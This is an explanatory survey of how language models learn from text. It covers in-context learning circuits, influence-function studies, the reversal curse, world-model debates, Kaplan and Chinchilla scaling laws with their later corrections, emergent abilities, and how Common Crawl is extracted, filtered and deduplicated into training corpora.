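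Other findings suggest that large language models are only roughly Bayesian. When the order of examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor's forecast shouldn't change on average after it samples the next example from that forecast and treats it as data. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence from that year that language models don't reliably satisfy this condition, called the martingale property.

### Circuits for using context

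Xie and colleagues describe what an ideal predictor would compute, but not how a transformer might compute it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the mechanism to attention heads, the attention operations that run in parallel in each layer.

Suppose a story introduces someone called Velda Marsh and later mentions "Velda" again. In an early layer, one head copies information about each token into the vector of the next token, so the vector for "Marsh" records that "Velda" came before it. When the model reaches the second "Velda", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that record to attend to "Marsh" and raises the score of "Marsh" as the next token. The circuit works even on random tokens, because it copies whatever followed last time and doesn't depend on memorized phrases.

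Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as the models suddenly got better at using context. When the researchers changed the architecture so that these heads formed at a different point, the improvement shifted to the same point. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of the benefit of context. The researchers suspected that looser versions of these heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning, but they described their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

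They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. Most people use the term to mean doing a task correctly after a few solved examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used both measures to compare induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output encodes the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task and inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers. If the correct answer became more probable, that head carried information about the task.

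Removing function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy on tasks with solved examples. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads did, as long as the main function-vector heads were kept. Removing induction heads affected the loss at later tokens more than removing function-vector heads did in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same difference between the two kinds of head in three further models.

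Induction heads still matter a lot when the task is mainly to continue a pattern. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching them off reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, while a model with 3 billion kept some of its ability. Induction heads may also develop into something more general. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started as induction heads earlier in training, but found no cases of the reverse.

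### Procedures and facts

These circuits show how a model uses its prompt, but not which training documents taught it to solve a problem. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to trace those documents for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

Retraining a model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect from gradients:

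influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

Here L is the loss on the document, f measures how well the model predicts a particular answer, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the parameters would shift if the document had slightly more weight in training, and multiplying it by ∇f gives the shift's effect on how well the model predicts the answer. Ruis and colleagues used this method to rank 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems per model.

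A document that stated the answer ranked among the 500 most influential for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the maths problems, answers appeared among the top 500 documents twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, although many of the intermediate results occurred elsewhere in the sample.

The influential documents for maths usually showed a method. For each of 20 problems about the slope of a line, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one with the slope formula or a program for calculating the slope. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with the others, while most factual questions depended on different documents from one another. Pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common near the top of the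 maths rankings as in the corpus.

This is good evidence that a model can learn a method from text and apply it to new numbers, at least for easy problems. But the sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens, so Ruis and colleagues may have missed rare documents that mattered more. They think this is unlikely because subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are common. Influence also rarely carried over from one type of problem to another, so the study doesn't show that models learn reasoning as a single general skill.

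Experiments with meaningless training data support the same conclusion. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), briefly training models on abstract sequences generated by algorithms improved their later training on language, code and maths. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that different kinds of generated data strengthen different algorithmic skills. Evidently, some of what a model learns from text is a set of reusable mechanisms that don't depend on the subject matter.

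Models can generalize surprisingly badly from facts they are trained on. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts, a model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name. Next-token training explains this fairly well, because it raises the probability of the description after the name but does not train the model to produce the name after the description. If the statement is in the prompt, models can usually reverse it.

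The problem depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks. On one of these tests GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%, but a modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, which also helped a great deal. They argued that more web text wouldn't solve the problem by itself, since most facts are rare and many appear in only one order. These experiments don't show how often current models fail in this way.

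### Does text teach a model about the world?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns patterns in the islanders' messages, and starts to impersonate one of them. This works for small talk, but when the other islander is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

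Later results have weakened the practical side of this argument. Bender and Koller showed that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and suggested that no pure language model could solve the problem. GPT-3, published within weeks of their paper, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. The web also contains far more text about bears than two islanders would ever telegraph to each other.

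Their main claim is about meaning rather than test scores, so better scores alone can't refute it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) disputed the claim's definition of meaning in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argued that much of a word's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts, and that a model can learn those relations from text. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, William Merrill and colleagues (2021) proved that statements in a text about which expressions are equal can be enough to recover relations of meaning, but only if expressions keep the same value in every context, which words in natural languages often don't.

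Bender and Koller also acknowledged that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data. Many current models are trained on images and rewarded for writing code that runs, so the original argument doesn't apply to them without changes.

Researchers can test the narrower question of whether a model that predicts sequences also represents the situation behind them. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. It almost always predicted a legal move. A small classifier could determine from the model's internal vectors which squares were empty and which player held the others, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the vectors to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position,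 which showed that it was using the board representation to predict moves.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that such representations can be badly flawed even when predictions are excellent. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed possible turns, but the street map implied by their predictions contained streets that don't exist, and the models failed much more often when forced to take detours. On the paper's tests, an Othello model trained on random legal games did well, while one trained on championship games did poorly, probably because experts visit only a narrow range of positions.

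A follow-up in 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used simulated planetary orbits. A transformer predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict forces, the results didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formula that best fitted them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has a usable picture of streets or gravity. These were small models trained on one kind of data, so their failures don't show that a large language model lacks such a picture.

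Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also wants AI systems to learn mostly from unlabelled data, but he thinks text is too limited a source and the next token is the wrong thing to predict. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large model gets from text. He has also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each token has an independent chance e of ruining the answer, an n-token answer stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about 37% for a thousand tokens and an error rate of 0.1%. But errors aren't independent, and models that reason in writing often correct their mistakes.

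His point about data is harder to dismiss, but the orbit experiment suggests that replacing words with observations wouldn't be enough, because that transformer was trained on the planets' positions and still didn't learn the law behind them. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposes predicting an abstract representation of what happens next, so that a system can ignore details it can't predict.

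## How much better do models get with more text and compute?

A model's loss on new text falls smoothly as the model gets bigger and trains on more text. To measure this trend, researchers train many fairly small models, record the final loss of each and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. Developers use scaling laws mainly to choose the number of parameters and tokens before training, because they can usually afford only one run at full size.

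### Power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a few months before GPT-3. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of WebText2. When a model had plenty of text and training time, its loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, not counting the vectors for the vocabulary.

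This is a power law, which means that multiplying N by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a drop of about 5%. The exponent for the amount of text was 0.095, so doubling the text lowered the loss by about 6%. For compute, divided optimally between parameters and text, the exponent was 0.050, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison. At a fixed N, a fortyfold change in the ratio of width to depth changed the loss by only a few percent.

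Bigger models also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for two years. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, 60% more than GPT-3, but was trained on no more text, about 300 billion tokens.

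### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found a different split of compute between model size and text. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and analysed them in three ways. In the easiest to follow, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes within each. Bigger models were trained on less text to stay within the budget. For each budget, the plot of loss against model size is shaped like a valley. Loss rises on the left because the models are too small to make good use of their text, and on the right because they were trained on too little of it.

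The compute-optimal model size is the one with the lowest loss for a given compute budget. Across the nine budgets, it grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the matching number of tokens grew as compute to the power 0.51. The other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.46 for model size, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. Parameters and text should therefore grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. By this estimate, a model the size of GPT-3 needed 3.7 trillion tokens to be compute-optimal, more than twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

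To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues used as much compute as Gopher's training had to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of texts, and scored 67.6% on MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects), where Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also used a slightly different optimizer and tokenizer.

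Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs ended while the rate was still high, and their loss looked worse than it should have. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by rebuilding Kaplan's set-up and correcting it step by step. The table gives their exponent for the best model size on one of two corpora.

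| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.835 |
| Also counting the compute of the output layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning batch size and optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.497 |

(The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw fit was 0.88, which they then adjusted for batch size.)

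The output layer accounts for most of the compute in very small models, so ignoring it distorted the lower end of the curve. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its peak, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, so small models needed extra text just to get through it. Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of training made little difference, and the last row reproduces the Chinchilla exponent with no decay. Hoffmann and colleagues had the right split between model size and text, but their explanation of why the earlier split was off was mostly wrong.

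### The loss formula

Their third method fitted a single formula to all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss in nats per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, an estimate of how unpredictable the text is. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. A and B determine how large these two terms are, and α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Compute, C, constrains N and D through C ≈ 6ND.

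Putting in the sizes of Chinchilla and Gopher gives:

| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Tokens, D | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Compute, 6ND | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Penalty for limited model, A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Penalty for limited text, B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Gopher's extra parameters save 0.03 nats, but its shortage of text costs 0.09.

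The best split for a given budget is the one where a small shift from parameters to text no longer changes the loss. With 6ND held fixed, that happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

For Chinchilla, the published constants make the left side 0.028 and the right side 0.046. This implies that a smaller model trained on even more text would have done better, although Chinchilla was supposed to be optimal.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research organization Epoch AI worked out what had gone wrong in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the position and colour of dots in a published figure. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both of Hoffmann and colleagues' other methods. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 explained part of the poor fit. The fitting program had also averaged the errors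 instead of summing them, which made it stop too early, as the Chinchilla team confirmed. Stopping early also made the error bars so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

Refitting gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the predicted losses are 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, so Chinchilla's is still lower, but the gap is less than half as wide as before. The two sides of the balance condition become 0.0283 and 0.0275, which means Chinchilla was almost exactly optimal after all. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter still holds under the corrected version of the formula that people usually quote for it.

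Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) checked the ratio of training tokens to parameters again in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, after noticing that the parameter counts in the original paper differ by up to 15.2% from what the listed architectures imply. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts and got a ratio of about 20 each time.

### Training past the optimum

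Few developers now stop at 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on about 170, and Qwen3-8B on about 4,500. Training past 20 is usually called over-training, as in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025). The term is slightly misleading, because the loss is still falling.

The Chinchilla rule minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute, without counting the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains the high ratios of tokens to parameters as a deliberate choice to get a small model that takes less compute to run. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to read or write one token, so the total compute saved by a smaller model grows with use.

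Under the corrected formula, a model with 32 billion parameters would need about 4.3 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97. Training it would take 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP, around 40% more than Chinchilla took. But once trained, it would use less than half as much compute per token, and after about 3.2 trillion tokens of use, the savings would equal the extra training compute.

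The case for training smaller models on more text is stronger when a model can make several attempts at each answer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fixes the compute available for each use of the model, so a model a tenth of the size can make ten attempts with the compute the larger one needs for one. If a single correct attempt is enough, as when a program can test the answers, the best ratio of training text to model size rises far above 20 tokens per parameter. The extra attempts won't help much when nobody can tell which one is right.

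### How far to trust the curves

A scaling law is a curve fitted to past training runs, and the next run may not lie on it. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large runs to compare. They also saw the best model size fall below the power-law trend at high compute, which would make the optimal size for large runs even smaller than the trend predicts. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that differences in set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to replicate their results.

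The constants are also specific to one corpus and one tokenizer. E shouldn't be read as the true entropy of English, because it rose from 1.69 to 1.82 when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same experiments. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter isn't universal either. Besiroglu and colleagues mention work in which better data lowered the best ratio.

The form of the equation is also unsettled. It adds the two penalties, which implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that this does not hold when models repeat a limited corpus, because larger models then lose more from the shortage. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the two penalties interact, as they did in Kaplan and colleagues' version. On one large grid of runs, this formula more than halved the error in predictions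 for larger models or more text, but it hardly improved the predictions furthest from the fitted runs.

Even if the corrected law holds perfectly, ten times Chinchilla's compute, split equally between parameters and text, would lower the predicted loss only from 1.97 to 1.92. The corrected gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was even smaller, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Evidently, a developer can't judge from the loss alone how much more useful a model will be.

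### Emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", as quoted in the 2025 review *Emergence*. When models were prompted with a few examples, this meant that they scored no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. If abilities arrive this way, researchers can't predict them from small trial runs.

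Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that applying a pass mark to a smoothly rising score produces a sudden jump.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it passes 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it passes 11% of the time, at 90% it passes 35%, and at 95% it passes 60%. Someone looking only at the pass rate would think the ability had appeared suddenly, even though the average loss per token had been falling all along.

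This explains many apparent jumps, but probably not all of them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a reply by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. Some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained when the abilities were scored with continuous metrics. Lu and colleagues attributed the supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. That would make the jumps less mysterious, but it wouldn't make any particular one easier to forecast.

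An all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, because someone who needs a correct sum gets little from a model that gets nine digits out of ten right. A smoother score can still show that a model is improving before its all-or-nothing score rises.

### Predicting benchmark scores

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate.

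The text used to measure the loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, at equal loss. RedPajama looked better for answering CoQA's questions when they measured the loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on program code.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They skipped the loss and predicted accuracy Q directly from compute:

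−log Q = A/C^α

with A and α fitted separately for each benchmark. Under this formula, if some multiple of compute takes accuracy from 25% to 50%, the same multiple again takes it to 71%. Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of any in the fit, the predictions on 12 benchmarks were off by 2 percentage points on average. The worst case was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at 5.6 points.

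The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and popular benchmarks, and they left out of the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. That is a sensible way to get a clean curve, but it removes the region where an ability has yet to appear. Their result therefore supports forecasting how fast a model will improve at something it can already do a little, but it is much less useful for predicting when a model will start to do something new. They also cite OpenAI, which predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute, although performance on individual problems didn't always follow the trend.

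Holding the training text fixed seems to matter a great deal when comparing models. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same data have similar abilities at the same loss, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differs, but this doesn't hold when the data differs. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), Kim, Chung and colleagues trained models with 3.4 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens from each of three web corpora. On all eight benchmarks they plotted, models ranked higher when the word frequencies in their corpus were closer to those in the test. When the researchers selected documents from one corpus to match seven tests more closely, scores on those tests rose, while the average on four other tests showed no trend. A higher benchmark score at the same scale may therefore mean only that the corpus resembles the test.

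Averaging the loss over all tokens also discards information, because a model may be improving quickly on the few tokens that matter for a task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a language model's accuracy on tasks from its losses on individual tokens and its scores so far. Over 66 tasks, the network's predictions were 44% better than those from curves based on the average loss.

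Post-training makes all these forecasts harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that instruction tuning and preference training can shift benchmark scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. It therefore estimates the best score developers can reach from a given amount of pretraining, rather than an average model's score.

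## How is a web crawl turned into training text?

C4 and RedPajama, the two web corpora that Lourie and colleagues compared at equal loss, both come largely from the same public archive, Common Crawl. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that almost all other developers who describe their training data use Common Crawl. Most of the archive is menus, spam and duplicate text, so developers don't train on it directly but make a long series of decisions about what to remove to produce each corpus.

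### What the crawler collects

Common Crawl is a nonprofit with about 18 staff that has crawled the web since 2008 and gives the results away. It publishes a new crawl roughly once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crawler fetched 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains in two weeks, averaging about 185 kilobytes each. A third of the addresses were new to the archive. Very little of the downloaded data is prose. The extracted text takes up about 7% as much space as the pages when both are compressed.

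No list of all web pages exists, so the crawler has to choose from the addresses it knows. Baack interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer in 2023, when the crawler's database held 25 billion addresses and a monthly crawl covered about 3 billion. The crawler ranks domains by harmonic centrality:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum runs over all other domains y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain with direct links from 100 others, and with 1,000 more domains two links away, scores 100 + 500 = 600. A higher score makes a domain more likely to be crawled and gets more of its pages into the archive. The crawler also favours pages it has never fetched, and it returns less and less often to pages that don't change, as Common Crawl (2026) explains. One month's archive may therefore hold only a small part of a site that earlier crawls covered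 well.

Common Crawl's archive leaves out much of the web. The crawler mostly skips PDFs, images and other media, and it takes only a sample of pages from each site, so no crawl contains all of Wikipedia. It cuts off files at 5 mebibytes (1 mebibyte before March 2025). Facebook has long blocked it. The New York Times and a growing number of other publishers also block it, some of whom dispute how well Common Crawl respects their wishes. Most of the text is English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. The engineer told Baack that the archive is a "very, very small" part of the web, and that he understood the web's size less every year.

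Common Crawl removes almost nothing except spam. Its director said this is because someone studying hate speech needs the data to include it. Common Crawl therefore leaves the cleaning to whoever builds a corpus from it.

### Getting the text out of a page

A crawled page is HTML, with its text scattered among navigation bars, scripts and styling. Common Crawl provides both the raw HTML and plain text extracted from it. C4 was built from the plain text, which was convenient but turned out to be a poor choice.

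Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared three ways of extracting text from the same web pages as part of DCLM, a project for comparing training corpora under controlled conditions. They applied the same filters to each version, trained a model on each, and scored the models on CORE, an average over 22 tasks in which random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 100. The models trained on text from two extraction tools, resiliparse and trafilatura, each scored at least 2.5 points higher than the model trained on the crawl's ready-made text. The two tools gave similar scores, so the team chose resiliparse, which was eight times faster.

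Most teams have chosen a text extractor for its speed or the amount of text it produces. *FLUX* (2026) compared two extractors on 10,000 crawl files. Resiliparse took under 7 hours and produced 279 billion tokens, while trafilatura took 47 hours and produced 137 billion. But the model trained on trafilatura's text had the higher benchmark average, 0.433 against 0.409.

In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of tool changes which pages survive filtering. They added a third tool, jusText, which splits a page into blocks and keeps those that look like running prose, judging by their length, links and number of common words. They then ran the output of all three tools through DCLM's filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one tool, only 39% survived with more than one. One tool may extract an article cleanly while another includes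 half a menu with it, causing the filters to reject the second version.

One remedy is to run all three tools and keep any page that passes the filter with at least one of them. With the same filter threshold for every tool, this raised the yield at the largest scale tested by 46%, from 386 to 565 billion tokens. The study's headline gain of 71% (662 billion tokens) also required a looser threshold for trafilatura and jusText, and it fell to 58% after another round of deduplication. Combining the tools left benchmark scores about the same.

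Loosening a filter also yields more text, so the useful comparison is with resiliparse alone, using a threshold loose enough to produce 650 billion tokens. The combined corpus scored 0.5 points higher on CORE, which is within the noise between training runs, and 3.4 points higher on MMLU. This is decent evidence that the extra pages are worth including, but not that they make a model much better.

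The choice of extraction tool matters far more for tables and code. In one comparison, a fifth of the training text for a model with 7 billion parameters was pages with data tables. When resiliparse had extracted the pages, the model correctly answered 11.9% of a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. It answered 3.7% with trafilatura, which often lost the contents of cells, and 1.6% with jusText, which usually deletes tables. A benchmark average without table questions would not have shown this difference.

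### Language and rules

Most corpus builders next sort pages by language, usually with a small classifier that uses short runs of letters. *The Pile* (2021), a corpus that mixes web pages with 21 other sources, did this earlier, on the raw HTML, because jusText can't extract text unless the language is specified. Discarding non-English pages early halved the computation. jusText couldn't have handled Chinese or Japanese in any case, since it relies on spaces between words.

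Small errors in language identification can ruin the corpus of a small language. If a crawl holds 2 billion English pages and 1 million pages in a rarer language, and the classifier mistakes one English page in a thousand for the rarer language, that language's corpus will contain 2 million English pages, twice the number of real ones. In 2026, Common Crawl and several partners released CommonLID, a test for such classifiers. Volunteers labelled more than 350,000 lines of web text in 109 languages for it.

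Next, a program applies rules that don't require understanding the text. C4, the classic example, kept only lines that ended in a full stop or another closing punctuation mark, which removed menus and buttons. Freeburg (2026) points out in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that this rule also deletes nearly every heading, because headings don't end in full stops.

C4's makers also deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) reconstructed what this blocklist had removed. Only about 31% of a sample of the deleted pages fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Using a dialect classifier, they estimated that the list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% of those in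 White-aligned English. Dialect classifiers make mistakes, but the gap between 42% and 6% is too large for those mistakes alone to explain. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also unusually likely to be removed, and many of these were neither sexual nor offensive.

Rules that have nothing to do with offensive words can be just as imprecise. In *CuraWeb* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan checked a widely used set of rules. One rule deletes a page if less than 80% of it is alphabetic. This removes garbled text, but it also removes a mathematical derivation in which 40% of the characters are digits, brackets and operators. The researchers lowered that threshold to 26%, relaxed two other rules and dropped five. They didn't apply any of the rules to pages that a classifier had recognized as maths, science or code.

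The effect on their corpus was large. The original rules would have left 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion documents, and the revised ones left 34.2 billion. The full sequence up to that point, and one stage beyond it, looked like this:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages extracted from crawls of 2013 to 2024 | 184.9 billion |
| Keeping one copy of each identical document | 41.4 billion |
| Blocking known spam and adult sites | 39.1 billion |
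| Revised rules | 34.2 billion |
| Minimum scores for writing, coherence, completeness and safety | 23.2 billion |

Filtering by model-based scores in the last step removed about a third of what the revised rules had let through, so the extra 21.5 billion documents weren't all good. But the older rules would have removed some good pages before any model could score them.

### Finding near-duplicates

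The largest cut in that table came from deleting identical documents. This takes little computation. A program computes a hash, a short number determined by the whole text, and keeps one document for each hash. But two pages that differ only by a single date have completely different hashes, so the program keeps both. The web is full of such pages, such as press releases with a local newspaper's name at the top.

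To find near-duplicate pages, corpus builders usually list every overlapping run of, say, five words in each document, then divide the number of distinct runs that two documents share by the number that occur in either. If two pages have 700 distinct runs each and share 600, then 800 occur in at least one of them, and the similarity s is 600/800, or 0.75.

The similarity s of two documents is the fraction of their distinct word runs that appear in both. Computing s exactly for every pair among billions of documents is impractical, so MinHash estimates it. MinHash assigns every run of words a random-looking number and records only the smallest number in each document. Every run in the two documents combined is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two recorded numbers match if and only if both documents contain that run, so they match with probability s. Repeating this with different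 numberings gives each document a short signature, and the fraction of positions where two signatures match estimates s.

FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that Penedo and colleagues (2024) built at Hugging Face, uses 112 numberings, grouped into 14 bands of 8. The program treats two documents as near-duplicates if they agree on all 8 minima in at least one band. One band matches with probability s⁸ and fails with probability 1 − s⁸, and all 14 fail with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. The probability of catching a pair is therefore

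P(caught) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

| Similarity s | Probability of being caught |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% |

The bands make the search for near-duplicates fast, because the program compares two documents only if they land in the same group for at least one band. They also make the chance of catching a pair rise steeply with similarity. The program catches fewer pairs with more hashes in each band and more pairs with more bands, so the builder can set how similar two pages must be to count as duplicates.

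MinHash still misses pages that share a template but differ in details throughout. Li, Zhou and colleagues found groups of hundreds of thousands of such pages, such as salary calculators for each American state. To catch them, they compared embeddings, vectors that a model computes to represent a document's meaning. But even among pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more, 37.5% were not duplicates. Requiring evidence from several similar documents lowered that to 28%, which is still high. Technical documents are especially likely to be wrongly flagged as duplicates because they share so much vocabulary.

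More deduplication isn't always better. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all the crawls at once, which left about 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on the result did hardly any better than models trained without this step. In one old crawl, the pages they kept were worse than the pages they deleted. Pages that have been copied or recrawled for years are often useful, while automatically generated lists of keywords may be unique and so survive deduplication. They got better results by deduplicating each crawl separately, which left several copies of some pages in the corpus.

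The choice of deduplication algorithm seems to matter less. Li, Fang and colleagues compared MinHash with a Bloom filter, a compact record of passages already processed. The resulting models scored within 0.2 points of each other on CORE. The researchers used the Bloom filter for their final corpus because it scaled better to more than 10 terabytes of text.

### Classifiers that judge quality

Rules and deduplication leave a lot of dull text, so most newer corpora include only the pages that a trained classifier scores highest. GPT-3's developers did something similar in 2020, and later experiments showed how much the choice of classifier matters.

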